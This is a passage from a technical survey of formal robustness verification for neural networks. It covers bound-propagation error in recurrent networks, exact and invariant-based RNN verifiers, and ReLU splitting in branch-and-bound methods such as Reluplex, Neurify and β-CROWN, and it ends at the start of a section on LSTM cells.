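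Relaxation error accumulates severely over a long sequence if the recurrent matrix amplifies and many neurons have pre-activation intervals that cross zero but lie mostly above it. Accumulation is mild if the matrix contracts, the sequence is short, or most neurons are stable. If no pre-activation is exactly zero, a small enough perturbation radius keeps every ReLU neuron from crossing zero, and the bounds are exact at any sequence length. Some of the amplification comes from the network itself, which multiplies a change in an early frame by the same matrices while its neurons stay on. Large early coefficients can therefore reflect a sensitive network as well as a loose bound.

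For tanh and sigmoid, the upper and lower lines usually have different slopes, so the gaps and coefficients no longer give the exact distance between the bounds. The coefficients are still products of slopes and recurrent matrices. A neuron whose whole interval lies on the flat part of the curve has slopes near 0, so it damps whatever passes through it.

### Wider intervals at later timesteps

Earlier errors also enlarge later gaps by widening the intervals. If a pre-activation truly ranges from 0.1 to 1 but earlier errors lower its proven lower bound by 0.2, the interval becomes −0.1 to 1. The interval now crosses zero, so a neuron that needed no relaxation has a gap of 0.09.

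The one-neuron network with recurrent weight 1.5 shows how relaxation error builds up. Suppose the input weight is 1, there are no biases, and every clean frame is 0 and can change by up to 1. The next table compares the true intervals with those that backward propagation computes from parallel lines.

| Timestep | True interval | Computed interval | Gap over true interval | Gap over computed interval |
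|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 to 1 | −1 to 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | −1 to 2.5 | −1.75 to 2.5 | 0.71 | 1.03 |
| 3 | −1 to 4.75 | −2.54 to 4.75 | 0.83 | 1.66 |
| 4 | −1 to 8.13 | −3.49 to 8.13 | 0.89 | 2.44 |

The true lower end stays at −1 because the previous activation cannot be negative, but the computed one drifts downwards because the lower line of each envelope allows negative activations. If the score is $a^{(4)}$, the two linear bounds are 5.69 apart with the computed intervals and would be 4.06 apart with the true ones, so the widening has added 40 per cent to the error after only four timesteps. The true intervals give steeper slopes, and so larger coefficients, but their smaller gaps more than offset this.

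Interval arithmetic would find the true intervals in this example, because with a single neuron there are no terms that cancel. A verifier can keep the tighter of the two intervals at each timestep, but with many interacting neurons both will usually be too wide.

### Contracting networks and a bound without intervals

Training can keep the product of matrices small. For *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification for Recurrent Neural Networks via Convex Relaxation* (2025), Hamelbeck and Schiffer trained 100 tanh networks to predict the water levels in three simulated tanks. They used a penalty that pushed the spectral norm of the recurrent matrix below 1. They then bounded each network's Lipschitz constant, the largest possible ratio of a change in the output to the change in the input that caused it.

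Their method, RNN-SDP, compares two runs of the unrolled network. The slope of tanh always lies between 0 and 1. If a neuron's pre-activation differs by $\Delta v$ between the runs and its activation by $\Delta a$, then

$$\Delta a\,(\Delta a - \Delta v) \le 0 .$$

RNN-SDP gives each neuron's inequality a non-negative weight and searches for the smallest number $\rho$ for which the weighted inequalities imply

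$$\|\Delta \text{output}\|_2^2 \;\le\; \rho\,\|\Delta \text{input}\|_2^2 .$$

This is a semidefinite program, a convex problem that standard solvers handle. Its solution gives $L = \sqrt{\rho}$, a proven upper bound on the Lipschitz constant. The basic method uses no pre-activation intervals, so the widening shown in the table above cannot occur. It also treats the initial hidden state as part of the input, which matters for controllers that restart their model often.

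Hamelbeck and Schiffer tested sequences of 1 to 100 timesteps. They used gradient ascent to search for the pair of inputs with the largest ratio, which gave a lower bound on the true constant. At length 1 the certified bound was less than 1 per cent above the best ratio found. For long sequences the difference settled at about 30 per cent, though some of that may be because the search missed the largest ratio. They attribute most of the difference to compounding over-approximation. One would expect it to level off when the recurrent matrix contracts.

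A Lipschitz bound also yields a robustness certificate for a classifier. The difference between two scores changes by at most $\sqrt{2}\,L$ times the size of the whole perturbation, which is at most $\sqrt{m}\,\varepsilon$. If the predicted class leads by $\Delta$ on the clean input, every radius below

$$\frac{\Delta}{L\sqrt{2m}}$$

is safe. But $L$ has to hold for every input, so one steep region anywhere lowers the certified radius everywhere. Hamelbeck and Schiffer tried to use the known range of the inputs to tighten the slopes neuron by neuron, which reduced the bound by only 1.1 per cent on average.

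The training constraint also limits the network's memory, because a contracting network's sensitivity to a frame decays exponentially with the frame's age. In the worst pair of 100-step inputs that the search found, the sequences were identical at first and diverged only near the end. This decay may be acceptable for water tanks, but it is a serious restriction for a classifier that has to use information from the start of a sentence.

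### Exact unrolling

Akintunde, Kevorchian and colleagues (2019), in *Verification of RNN-Based Neural Agent-Environment Systems*, eliminated the relaxation error. Their tool, RNSVerify, unrolls a ReLU network and translates it into a mixed-integer linear program, a set of linear constraints in which some variables can only be 0 or 1. These variables record which ReLUs are on. The solver either finds a counterexample to the property or proves that there are none. The procedure is sound and complete for runs of a given length.

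They proposed two ways of unrolling the network. The first multiplies all frames by the input weights at the start and carries the results forward until they are needed. The second carries the raw frames forward and multiplies each one at its own time step. Both compute exactly the same function as the recurrent network, but the second needs fewer variables if a frame has fewer entries than the hidden state.

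The test case was a network with 16 hidden units that pushes a pendulum left or right to keep it upright. Each query checked whether the pendulum could fall more than a given angle to the left after $n$ steps. At eight steps, the first unrolling produced 11,130 variables and the solver took between 4 and 12 minutes. The second produced 4,970 variables and the solver took less than a second, although one of the seven-step queries took 32 seconds. For three steps and a small angle, RNSVerify returned a run in which the network kept pushing the pendulum in the direction it was falling, which is a real flaw in the controller.

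RNSVerify is slow because each additional timestep adds another copy of the hidden neurons and their binary variables. In a later comparison by other researchers, it failed to finish a 180-step query within 24 hours, even though the network had only one small hidden layer. The method also does not cover tanh or sigmoid.

Later work in the same line studied agents that act in uncertain environments. *Bounded and Unbounded Verification of RNN-Based Agents in Non-deterministic Environments* (Hosseini and Lomuscio) gave a more efficient mixed-integer encoding and added a sound algorithm for runs of unlimited length. *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents* (Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti) extended the approach to all of linear temporal logic, a language for stating what must hold and when.

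### Invariants in place of timesteps

The 180-step comparison comes from Jacoby, Barrett and Katz (2020), in *Verifying Recurrent Neural Networks using Invariant Inference*, whose own tool, RnnVerify, answered the same query in 2.5 seconds. It avoids unrolling by means of an invariant, a statement that holds at the first timestep and, if it holds at one timestep, also holds at the next. Their invariants bound each memory unit, which stores a hidden neuron's previous value, by a linear function of time:

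$$\alpha_l\,(t-1) \;\le\; \tilde v^{(t)} \;\le\; \alpha_u\,(t-1).$$

Their small example has one hidden neuron, which adds its stored value from the previous timestep to the current input and applies ReLU. The inputs lie between −3 and 3, and the question is whether the output can reach 16 within five timesteps. The proposed invariant is that the stored value is at most $3(t-1)$. At $t=1$ the stored value is 0, so the invariant holds. If it holds at timestep $t$, the new value is at most $3(t-1)+3 = 3t$, so it also holds at $t+1$. The output therefore never exceeds 15 in five timesteps.

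RnnVerify automates both parts of this argument. It replaces each memory unit with an ordinary input and adds an input for the time, which produces a feed-forward network almost the same size as the original. Marabou, a feed-forward verifier, first checks that the invariant carries over from one timestep to the next, then tries to prove the property from it. If the second proof fails, RnnVerify tightens the invariant and tries again. When a layer has several memory units, a weaker bound on one can invalidate the proof of another, so RnnVerify uses a mixed-integer program to search for all the layer's constants together.

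The main experiment used six speaker-recognition networks of about 220 neurons each. Most neurons had no memory, and the recurrent part consisted of one or two layers with 2, 4 or 8 memory units. Jacoby and colleagues gave each network 25 random inputs that stayed constant over time, allowed each coordinate to change by up to 0.01, and tested every input length from 2 to 20. RnnVerify proved 1,919 of the 2,850 queries, taking a median of 5.4 seconds and at most about an hour and a half. Each query compared the predicted class only with the runner-up, whereas a full certificate has to rule out every other class.

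The invariant removes the repeated relaxation but introduces its own looseness. Jacoby and colleagues proved fewer queries for longer sequences because the linear bounds keep widening with time, while the neurons' actual values usually don't grow much. Although backward bound propagation works well for contracting networks, linear bounds in time fit them especially badly because the hidden state levels off while the bound keeps rising.

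### Following sets of hidden states

Another approach computes the set of all hidden states the network can reach at each timestep. ReLU is linear on either side of zero, so a verifier can cut the set wherever a neuron's pre-activation changes sign and map each piece forward without error. With $n$ hidden neurons, one piece can split into $2^n$ pieces, and each of those can split again at the next timestep.

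*Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Cognitive Tasks via Reachability Analysis*, by Zhang, Shinn and colleagues, applied this to long runs (110 timesteps) of a very narrow network (7 hidden neurons). The network performed a neuroscience task in which it judged whether noisy dots were drifting left or right, then reported the direction. The property to verify was that the network always decides correctly if every input in the stimulus phase lies in a given range. The verifier represented the reachable states as a union of polytopes (bodies with flat faces) and used two methods to limit the number of polytopes.

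The first is counterexample-guided refinement. Once there are more than about 50 polytopes, the verifier merges the pieces that came from the same parent into their convex hull, the smallest convex body that contains them. The hull may include states that the network can't reach, so if it leads to a possible violation, the verifier returns to the exact pieces it merged and propagates those instead.

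The second method looks for an invariant polytope. During one phase of the task the inputs stay in the same range, so the same transition applies at every timestep. If that transition maps a polytope into itself, no later state in that phase can leave the polytope, and the verifier can stop propagating it. Unlike the bounds in RnnVerify, this region doesn't grow with time.

Exact propagation combined with interval arithmetic settled 23 of 30 stimulus ranges within a limit of 100 minutes each. Refinement raised this to 25 (the breakdown by difficulty adds up to 26) and invariants to 27. All three methods failed on the same three ranges, where the number of faces reached about 100,000 within 15 timesteps. An exact method based on star sets settled those three in half a second each, but settled only 19 ranges overall. Zhang, Shinn and colleagues reached by far the longest exact or nearly exact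 runs of this period, but with a hidden layer of only 7 neurons. They acknowledge that rounding in the polytope libraries can affect the results, though they consider the errors insignificant.

A star set describes a body by a centre, a list of directions, and linear constraints on how far a point can move along each direction. The verifier applies a matrix by multiplying the centre and the directions by it, without changing the constraints. It cuts the set where a neuron's input is zero by adding one constraint. It never has to list the body's faces, so the three difficult ranges were not a problem.

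Tran, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks with Star Reachability*, developed this representation for recurrent networks. The verifier never builds an unrolled network, but each new frame adds directions and constraints to the star, so its description still grows with the sequence. For a network with $n$ hidden neurons and $p$ output neurons, the exact method can produce up to $2^{Tn+p}$ stars after $T$ timesteps.

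They measured the actual growth in the number of stars on a small speaker-recognition network with one hidden layer. For 10 of the 25 inputs, cutting never increased the number, which was still one after 20 timesteps. For the worst input, the count rose from 3 at 5 timesteps to 34 at 10, 377 at 15 and 4,181 at 20, growing by a factor of about 1.6 per timestep. The 20-timestep run for that input took over six minutes. On average, the exact method was about ten times as fast as RNSVerify at 20 timesteps.

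These exact results cast doubt on RnnVerify. Jacoby and colleagues had reported the small network robust for all 25 inputs at every length, but Tran and colleagues found counterexamples for 12 of them at 20 timesteps. Some of the disagreement could come from the queries, since the network may assign a counterexample to a class other than the runner-up. This explains less convincingly why RnnVerify still reported the network robust for all 25 inputs when the allowed change was raised from 0.01 to 1. An error in the implementation seems more likely than one in the inductive argument, which is simple, but in either case the tool's counts may be unreliable.

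Tran and colleagues also built an approximate version, which keeps a single star. For each cross-zero neuron, it adds a variable confined to the triangle that encloses ReLU, and it keeps the constraints that link this variable to the others. The following table gives the number of inputs out of 25 that this version proved robust on each of the six larger networks, followed by RnnVerify's number.

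| Memory units in the two layers | 5 timesteps | 10 timesteps | 15 timesteps | 20 timesteps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 0 | 25 / 25 | 25 / 25 | 24 / 25 | 23 / 25 |
| 2 and 2 | 23 / 25 | 21 / 25 | 10 / 25 | 9 / 25 |
| 4 and 0 | 24 / 25 | 24 / 14 | 24 / 12 | 25 / 12 |
| 4 and 2 | 22 / 19 | 20 / 16 | 18 / 16 | 18 / 15 |
| 4 and 4 | 25 / 25 | 25 / 8 | 25 / 8 | 21 / 8 |
| 8 and 0 | 22 / 2 | 17 / 2 | 20 / 2 | 17 / 2 |

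The effect of sequence length depends on the network. Between 5 and 20 timesteps, the star method lost no proofs on the network with 4 and 0 memory units, but lost more than half on the one with 2 and 2. Some of the inputs it could no longer certify may not be robust. Still, the difference is consistent with the algebra, in which a network's weights and slopes determine whether errors grow or shrink.

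The star method proved 2,463 of the 2,850 queries. RnnVerify proved 2,191 in this rerun, more than its developers had reported. The star method was precise but slow, because it solves linear programs to find the range of each cross-zero neuron. On the network with 4 and 4 memory units, it averaged 509 seconds per input at 20 timesteps. Quick estimates of the ranges cut the time to under half a second but reduced the number of proofs from 21 to 12.

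The recurrent layers in these speaker-recognition networks had at most 8 memory units, compared with up to 128 hidden neurons in Lin and Hong's image classifiers. *Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks* (Zhang and Xu, 2026) continues the exact approach with hybrid zonotopes, which use binary variables to describe many pieces as a single object. To save computation, it relaxes some of the cross-zero ReLUs, chosen by the area of the triangle that encloses each one. This area measures the error introduced at each ReLU, but not how much the recurrence will enlarge that error before it reaches the output.

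## Splitting ReLU intervals at zero in feed-forward networks, 2017 to 2021

Exact set-based methods cut the set of hidden states wherever a neuron's pre-activation changes sign, so the number of pieces can multiply at every timestep. A verifier that uses linear envelopes can make the same cut at a few chosen neurons and keep the envelopes for the others. Between 2017 and 2021, researchers worked out how to do this for feed-forward ReLU networks.

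### Two linear cases

When the interval $[l, u]$ of a neuron's pre-activation $v$ crosses zero, the verifier can split it at zero into $[l, 0]$ and $[0, u]$. ReLU returns 0 on the negative branch and $v$ on the positive branch, so both lines of the envelope coincide with the function and the gap $-lu/(u-l)$ disappears on each branch. No other split point removes the gap on both branches. If the verifier splits the interval from −1 to 1 at 0.5, the left branch still crosses zero and has a gap of 0.33.

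Every permitted input belongs to at least one branch, so certifying robustness requires a positive margin on both. The margin for the whole problem is the smaller of the two. A counterexample in either branch ends the search.

Consider a network with one input $x$ between −1 and 1, in which the predicted class leads its only rival by

$$\text{ReLU}(x + 0.5) - \text{ReLU}(x) + 0.2 .$$

The lead is never less than 0.2, so the network is robust. To prove this with linear envelopes, the verifier needs a lower line for $\text{ReLU}(x+0.5)$, which has a positive coefficient, and an upper line for $\text{ReLU}(x)$, which has a negative one. The lower line can be $\alpha(x + 0.5)$ for any slope $\alpha$ from 0 to 1. The upper line is $0.5x + 0.5$. Together they give

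$$\text{lead} \;\ge\; (\alpha - 0.5)\,x + 0.5\,\alpha - 0.3 \;\ge\; 0.5\,\alpha - 0.3 - |\alpha - 0.5| .$$

The last expression is largest at $\alpha = 0.5$, where it equals −0.05, so no choice of lower slope certifies the network. A linear-programming solver that uses the whole triangle around each ReLU cannot improve this bound, because the two triangles allow a lead of −0.05 at $x = -0.5$.

Splitting $\text{ReLU}(x)$ at zero gives two branches. On the positive branch it equals $x$, and the lead is at least $\alpha(x+0.5) - x + 0.2$. With $\alpha = 1$ the $x$ terms cancel and the bound is 0.7. On the negative branch $\text{ReLU}(x)$ is 0, and the lead is at least $\alpha(x+0.5) + 0.2$. Here $\alpha = 0$ gives 0.2, while $\alpha = 1$ would give −0.3. Both margins, 0.7 and 0.2, are positive, and the smaller is the true minimum. The verifier never split the other neuron, but splitting this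 one let it use a different lower slope $\alpha$ for the other neuron on each branch.

The drawback of splitting is the number of sub-problems it can create. Splitting each branch a second time makes four, and $n$ splits along every path make $2^n$, which exceeds a million at 20 neurons and a billion at 30. The actual number is often much smaller because the verifier stops splitting a branch once it has certified it. Some combinations of signs are also impossible. In the example, $x$ cannot be positive while $x + 0.5$ is negative, so only three of the four combinations contain inputs.

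### The branch condition also limits the inputs

Removing a neuron's relaxation error does not always improve the margin. Suppose the lead is $\text{ReLU}(x) + 0.3$ on the same input range. Its true minimum is 0.3, but the parallel lower line $0.5x$ gives only $-0.5 + 0.3 = -0.2$. (A lower slope of 0 would certify this case without a split.)

After a split, the lead on the positive branch is exactly $x + 0.3$. This branch contains only inputs with $x \ge 0$, so the minimum lead is 0.3, the same as on the negative branch. If the verifier instead minimises over the whole input range, it gets −0.7 at $x = -1$, which is worse than before the split. The split therefore succeeds only if the branch condition restricts the inputs as well as the activation.

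With a single neuron and a single input, the verifier can enforce a split's condition by shortening the input range. In a deeper network, the condition applies to a hidden neuron whose pre-activation depends on many inputs, and the simple formula for the largest value of a linear function over the permitted region no longer applies. Much of the research on splitting has looked for ways to enforce such conditions with little computation.

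### Reluplex and splitting as a last resort

Reluplex, the 2017 verifier of Katz and colleagues, searches for a counterexample by extending the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear constraints. It represents each ReLU by two variables, one for the pre-activation and one for the activation, and temporarily allows the activation to differ from the ReLU of the pre-activation. Reluplex first repairs any violated linear constraints, then picks a ReLU whose two values are inconsistent and changes one of them, which may violate other constraints. It splits a ReLU only after repairing it five times.

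A split sets either the lower or the upper bound of the pre-activation to zero. Because this bound is a linear constraint, the simplex method automatically restricts the inputs too. Reluplex also uses it to tighten the bounds of other variables, and Katz and colleagues often found that after splitting about 10 per cent of the ReLUs, the rest needed no splitting. If a branch leads to contradictory bounds, Reluplex identifies the earlier split responsible and can undo several nested splits at once.

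Postponing the splits let Reluplex answer all eight simple queries about aircraft collision-avoidance networks, the slowest in 93 seconds. The commercial solver Gurobi answered three of them in about a second each and timed out after four hours on each of the other five. According to its logs, Gurobi was fast only when it didn't need to split cases.

In a harder test, Reluplex proved for 41 of 45 networks that the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a set threshold when the other aircraft is distant and slow. These networks recommend the action with the lowest score. Reluplex used about 1.5 million splits, or 37,000 per network, far fewer than the $2^{300}$ possible combinations of active and inactive ReLUs in a network with 300 of them.

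### Neurify adds splits to linear envelopes

Wang, Pei and colleagues (2018) combined splitting with fast linear bounds in *Efficient Formal Safety Analysis of Neural Networks*. Their tool, Neurify, encloses each cross-zero ReLU between the same parallel lines as Fast-Lin, which appeared the same year. It then uses a linear solver to check whether the bounds allow a counterexample. If they don't, the property holds. If the solver finds a candidate counterexample, Neurify runs it through the real network. A false counterexample indicates relaxation error, so Neurify splits one neuron at zero.

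Each branch becomes a new linear problem whose constraints include the input limits and the branch condition. On the positive branch of the second example, the constraint $x \ge 0$ would let the solver show that $x + 0.3$ cannot be negative.

ReluVal, an earlier tool from the same group, halved the range of an input instead of splitting a neuron. This worked well for collision-avoidance networks, which have five inputs. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, and halving the range of each one once would create $2^{784}$ boxes. A recurrent classifier that reads the image in strips receives the same 784 numbers, so halving input ranges is no more practical there.

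Wang, Pei and colleagues measured how much splitting helped on a convolutional MNIST network with 4,804 ReLUs. They tested 100 images at each $\ell_\infty$ radius and counted those that remained undecided.

| Radius | Linear bounds alone | With splitting |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 0 |
| 4 | 18 | 5 |
| 5 | 58 | 12 |
| 10 | 100 | 90 |
| 25 | 100 | 45 |

At radius 5, splitting settled 46 more images, many of which the linear bounds had apparently narrowly failed to settle. At radius 10, it settled only 10 more. At radius 25, it settled 55 more, probably through counterexamples, which become common and easy to find when the perturbations are large.

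Reluplex took about 7 to 150,000 times as long as Neurify on the collision-avoidance networks, depending on the property. Neurify also settled 162 of 220 queries about a self-driving-car network with over 10,000 ReLUs. It rounds its bounds outwards to guard against floating-point errors. This is a sensible precaution, since a rounding bug had led Reluplex to report false counterexamples on two safe networks.

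### Branch-and-bound as a common framework

*A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2017) had meanwhile described several verifiers as versions of one older optimisation method, branch-and-bound. The verifier keeps a list of unresolved branches, each with a lower bound on the lead. It then repeats four steps:

1. Take a branch from the list, for example the one with the lowest bound.
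2. Split it into smaller branches.
3. Compute a lower bound for each new branch, and discard those where the bound is positive.
4. Evaluate the network at some input in each remaining branch, and stop with a counterexample if the lead there is negative.

Once the list is empty, the verifier has certified the original input. If time runs out first, the smallest bound among the remaining branches is still a valid margin.

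*Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (Bunel, Lu and colleagues, 2019), an extended version of the work, covered Reluplex, Neurify and Planet. Planet is a 2017 verifier that fixes ReLUs as on or off one at a time and uses the triangle relaxation for the rest. In this framework, the three tools differ only in how they choose a branch, split it and compute its bounds, so researchers could change one component and measure the effect.

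One such experiment tested the effect of recomputing neurons' intervals after each split. A split restricts the inputs, so the intervals of the unsplit neurons may shrink too, but the verifier has to recompute them to benefit. Bunel and colleagues built a verifier that used the same relaxation and kind of split as Planet but recomputed every interval each time. On the collision-avoidance networks it did much better than Planet, even though it spent about 1.7 seconds on each branch, compared with 0.0015 for Planet. On a convolutional MNIST network, recomputing the intervals took so long that the verifier could not settle a single easy query within 100 seconds.

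The first example shows what recomputation can achieve. Suppose the verifier splits $\text{ReLU}(x + 0.5)$ this time and leaves $\text{ReLU}(x)$ relaxed. If it keeps the old interval for $\text{ReLU}(x)$, from −1 to 1, the margin is still −0.05 on both branches, even with the branch conditions enforced. If it recomputes the interval, the positive branch has $x$ between −0.5 and 1, and the upper line for $\text{ReLU}(x)$ becomes $\tfrac23(x + 0.5)$. The lead is then at least

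$$(x + 0.5) - \tfrac23 (x + 0.5) + 0.2 \;\ge\; 0.2 .$$

On the negative branch, $x$ is at most −0.5, so $\text{ReLU}(x) = 0$ and the lead is 0.2. The split therefore completes the proof if the verifier updates the other neuron's interval, and otherwise achieves nothing. In a recurrent network, a split at an early timestep can narrow the intervals at all later timesteps, so recomputing them has a greater potential benefit but also takes more computation.

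Bunel and colleagues also found that the best kind of split depends on the number of inputs. Their best method for the collision-avoidance networks split the inputs and settled 98.4 per cent of the queries within an hour, while Reluplex settled 79.3 per cent in two hours. That method did poorly on the MNIST networks, where BaBSR, their verifier that splits ReLUs, did best. BaBSR still solved a linear program for every branch, which took more than two seconds each time on the larger of the two MNIST networks.

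### β-CROWN builds the condition into the bound

CROWN's backward bound propagation is much faster than a linear-programming solver, and it runs well on graphics processors. But it has no means of enforcing a branch condition. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Beta-CROWN*, solved this problem with Lagrange multipliers. (Shiqi Wang led the work on both Neurify and β-CROWN.)

In the second example, every $x$ on the positive branch is at least 0. For any number $\beta \ge 0$, the term $-\beta x$ is therefore zero or negative there, and adding it can only lower the bound:

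$$x + 0.3 \;\ge\; (1 - \beta)\,x + 0.3 \qquad \text{for all } x \ge 0 .$$

The verifier may now minimise the right-hand side over the full range from −1 to 1, since including extra inputs can only lower the result further. This gives a margin of

$$0.3 - |1 - \beta| .$$

With $\beta = 0$, the lower bound on the margin is −0.7, the same as when the verifier ignores the split condition. With $\beta = 1$, it is 0.3, the exact minimum. Any $\beta$ between 0.7 and 1.3 gives a certificate. A bad choice of $\beta$ loosens the bound but never invalidates it, so the search for a good $\beta$ can stop at any time.

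The general method needs only a small change to the backward pass. Let $c_r$ be the backward coefficient of a split neuron $r$ when the verifier computes a lower bound. The coefficient of its pre-activation $v_r$ becomes

$$\Lambda_r = \begin{cases} c_r - \beta_r & \text{on the branch } v_r \ge 0,\\[2pt] \beta_r & \text{on the branch } v_r \le 0. \end{cases}$$

Without the multiplier, these would be the exact coefficients, $c_r$ for a neuron that is on and 0 for one that is off. The pass then continues towards the inputs as usual, so $\beta_r$ also affects the coefficients at earlier layers. It ends with a linear function of the inputs, and the dual-norm formula gives that function's minimum over the permitted region. β-CROWN repeats the pass, typically 20 times, using gradient ascent to improve the multipliers and the lower slopes $\alpha$.

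Wang, Zhang and colleagues proved that, for fixed intervals and $\ell_\infty$ perturbations, fast propagation with the best $\alpha$ and $\beta$ gives the same bound as a linear program with the branch conditions. β-CROWN can give a tighter bound than this linear program by also optimising the intervals. In the experiments, recomputing all the intervals for every branch was too slow, so the verifier computed them once at the start and then updated only those of the split neurons. This loosened the bounds but let the verifier examine many more branches.

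They compared verifiers on CIFAR-10 image classifiers, with 100 queries per network and a one-hour limit per query. The next table gives averages for two networks, Base and Deep. BaBSR enforces the branch conditions with a linear program. Fast-and-Complete, a slightly earlier verifier, uses CROWN and leaves these conditions out of its bounds.

| Verifier | Time, Base | Branches, Base | Timeouts, Base | Time, Deep | Branches, Deep | Timeouts, Deep |
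|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BaBSR | 2,368 s | 1,021 | 36% | 2,751 s | 401 | 39% |
| Fast-and-Complete | 695 s | 119,523 | 17% | 106 s | 2,455 | 1% |
| β-CROWN, BaBSR's choice of neuron | 226 s | 509,609 | 6% | 6.1 s | 205 | 0% |
| β-CROWN, improved choice of neuron | 118 s | 208,018 | 3% | 5.7 s | 41 | 0% |

On the Base network, BaBSR took over two seconds per branch and β-CROWN took less than half a millisecond, partly because β-CROWN processes many branches in parallel on a graphics processor. Branch counts for Base are hard to compare, because a fast verifier explores more branches on a difficult query before it times out. They are easier to compare on the Deep network, where the three faster methods hardly ever timed out. On that network, β-CROWN with BaBSR's method of choosing neurons needed about a twelfth as many branches as Fast-and-Complete. The two verifiers differ in other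 ways too, but much of the reduction probably comes from enforcing the split conditions.

Even when stopped early, the search can certify many more images than bounding alone. On one small convolutional MNIST network, CROWN without splitting certified 15.8 per cent of 1,000 images. β-CROWN, which adds splitting, certified 72.7 per cent in an average of seven seconds per image, and attacks showed that at most 73.2 per cent could be robust. On a larger CIFAR-10 network trained to resist attacks, splitting raised the certified share from 21.5 to 46.5 per cent. The upper limit there was 65 per cent, so nearly a fifth of the images remained undecided.

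The tool built on this method, α,β-CROWN, won the annual verification contest in 2021 and again in 2026. Ladner and colleagues report that it still handles branch conditions this way.

### Which neuron to split

Every split can double the work, so the choice of neuron matters a great deal. *Complete Verification via Multi-Neuron Relaxation Guided Branch-and-Bound* (2022) describes the ideal rule as minimising the total time spent computing bounds, which is usually close to minimising the number of sub-problems. The most direct approach is to compute the bounds on both branches for every cross-zero neuron and choose the neuron with the best result. This requires two bound computations per candidate, so practical verifiers use a score that takes less computation.

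Neurify ranks neurons by gradient, which measures how strongly the output depends on a neuron's input but not how much relaxation error the neuron causes. In the first example, the two neurons have coefficients 1 and −1, so the gradient cannot distinguish between them, although only one of the two splits works if the intervals are not recomputed.

BaBSR estimates the change in the bound itself. Let $b$ be the neuron's bias, $c$ its backward coefficient, $\lambda = u/(u-l)$ the slope of its parallel lines and $g$ its gap. Before the split, the bias contributes $\lambda c b$ to the lower bound. Afterwards it contributes $cb$ if the neuron is on and nothing if it is off. A neuron with a negative coefficient uses the upper line, which lowers the bound by $g|c|$, and the split removes this loss. The score of Bunel and colleagues, rewritten in these symbols, is

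$$s = \Big|\, \min\big( (1 - \lambda)\,c\,b,\; -\lambda\,c\,b \big) + g \max(-c, 0) \,\Big| .$$

BaBSR takes the minimum over the two branches, which is the smaller gain, because both branches need a certificate. In the first example, $\text{ReLU}(x)$ has $c = -1$, $b = 0$ and $g = 0.5$, so its score is 0.5. The other neuron has $c = 1$, $b = 0.5$ and $\lambda = 0.75$, so its score is 0.375. BaBSR therefore splits $\text{ReLU}(x)$, which is the right choice. The estimate is fairly rough, though, because the 0.375 is the size of an estimated loss, which the absolute value turns into a positive score.

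BaBSR's main advantage is speed, because one backward pass scores all the neurons. It leaves out the split's effect on the coefficients of earlier layers and on the intervals of other neurons. Bunel and colleagues found that the scores became almost useless on artificial networks in which the neurons of a layer were highly correlated, because splitting one neuron there changes the intervals of many others. The same omission could matter in an unrolled recurrent network, where a split at one timestep affects the intervals at later timesteps.

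On the MNIST network with 4,804 ReLUs, BaBSR did better than a mixed-integer solver at every level of difficulty, but on a version with 1,226 ReLUs it fell slightly behind on the hardest queries. Bunel and colleagues suspect that its scores become less reliable after many splits, a stage the search never reached on the larger network within the time limit.

*Improved Branch and Bound for Neural Network Verification via Lagrangian Decomposition* (2021) introduced a compromise called filtered smart branching. It uses BaBSR's scores to select a few candidates, computes quick bounds for the branches of each one, and splits the neuron with the largest measured improvement. This is the improved choice in the last row of the table above. Compared with BaBSR's rule, it cut the average number of branches on the Deep network from 205 to 41, but the time only from 6.1 to 5.7 seconds. On the Base network,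 where the searches were much longer, it roughly halved the time. A better choice of neuron thus pays off most on hard queries. (For recurrent networks, a later alternative is to select neurons by attribution, an estimate of how much each one contributes to the output.)

### When splitting settles every case

A branch-and-bound verifier for ReLU networks is complete if it can keep splitting until no branch has a cross-zero neuron, and then computes the exact minimum lead on each branch. The network and the branch conditions are then linear on each branch, so finding the minimum is a convex problem. The input is robust if the minimum is positive on every branch. If the minimum is negative on some branch, the input where it occurs is a counterexample.

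Splitting every neuron is not enough for certification if the bounds ignore the branch conditions. In the first example, splitting both neurons produces a branch with $x \ge 0$ and $x + 0.5 \le 0$. No input satisfies both conditions, so there is nothing to certify. But plain CROWN computes a lead of $-x + 0.2$ there, minimises it over the whole input range and gets −0.8. It can't certify the branch, and there are no neurons left to split. Verifiers based on plain CROWN therefore need a linear-programming solver to detect such empty branches.

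β-CROWN detects them with its multipliers. With $\beta_1$ for the condition $x \ge 0$ and $\beta_2$ for $x + 0.5 \le 0$, the bound becomes

$$(\beta_2 - \beta_1 - 1)\,x + 0.5\,\beta_2 + 0.2 .$$

Setting $\beta_1 = 0$ and $\beta_2 = 1$ removes $x$ and leaves a bound of 0.7, so the verifier can discard the branch. If both multipliers grow together, the bound increases without limit, which can happen only when a branch is empty. Wang, Zhang and colleagues used this fact to prove that β-CROWN with ReLU splitting is sound and complete without a separate solver.

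The completeness proof allows up to $2^N$ branches for $N$ neurons whose pre-activation intervals cross zero, and it assumes unlimited time. In practice, β-CROWN usually finishes or times out long before splitting every neuron. Completeness also depends on ReLU being linear on each side of zero. For tanh and sigmoid, splitting can reduce the relaxation error but never eliminate it.

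## Tighter bounds for gated cells, 2020 to 2025

While some researchers were learning to split ReLUs in feed-forward networks, those working on recurrent networks mostly tried to improve the envelopes. They focused on the LSTM (long short-term memory), the most widely used recurrent design, whose cells use sigmoid and tanh instead of ReLU.

### The cell and its products

An LSTM carries two vectors from one timestep to the next, the hidden state $a^{(t)}$ and a cell state $s^{(t)}$ that serves as longer-term memory. At each timestep it computes four vectors of pre-activations, each with its own weights:

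$$y^{q} = W^{qx} x^{(t)} + W^{qa} a^{(t-1)} + b^{q}, \qquad q \in \{f, i, g, o\}.$$

It then updates the two states:

$$s^{(t)} = \sigma(y^f) \odot s^{(t-1)} + \sigma(y^i) \odot \tanh(y^g), \qquad a^{(t)} = \sigma(y^o) \odot \tanh(s^{(t)}).$$

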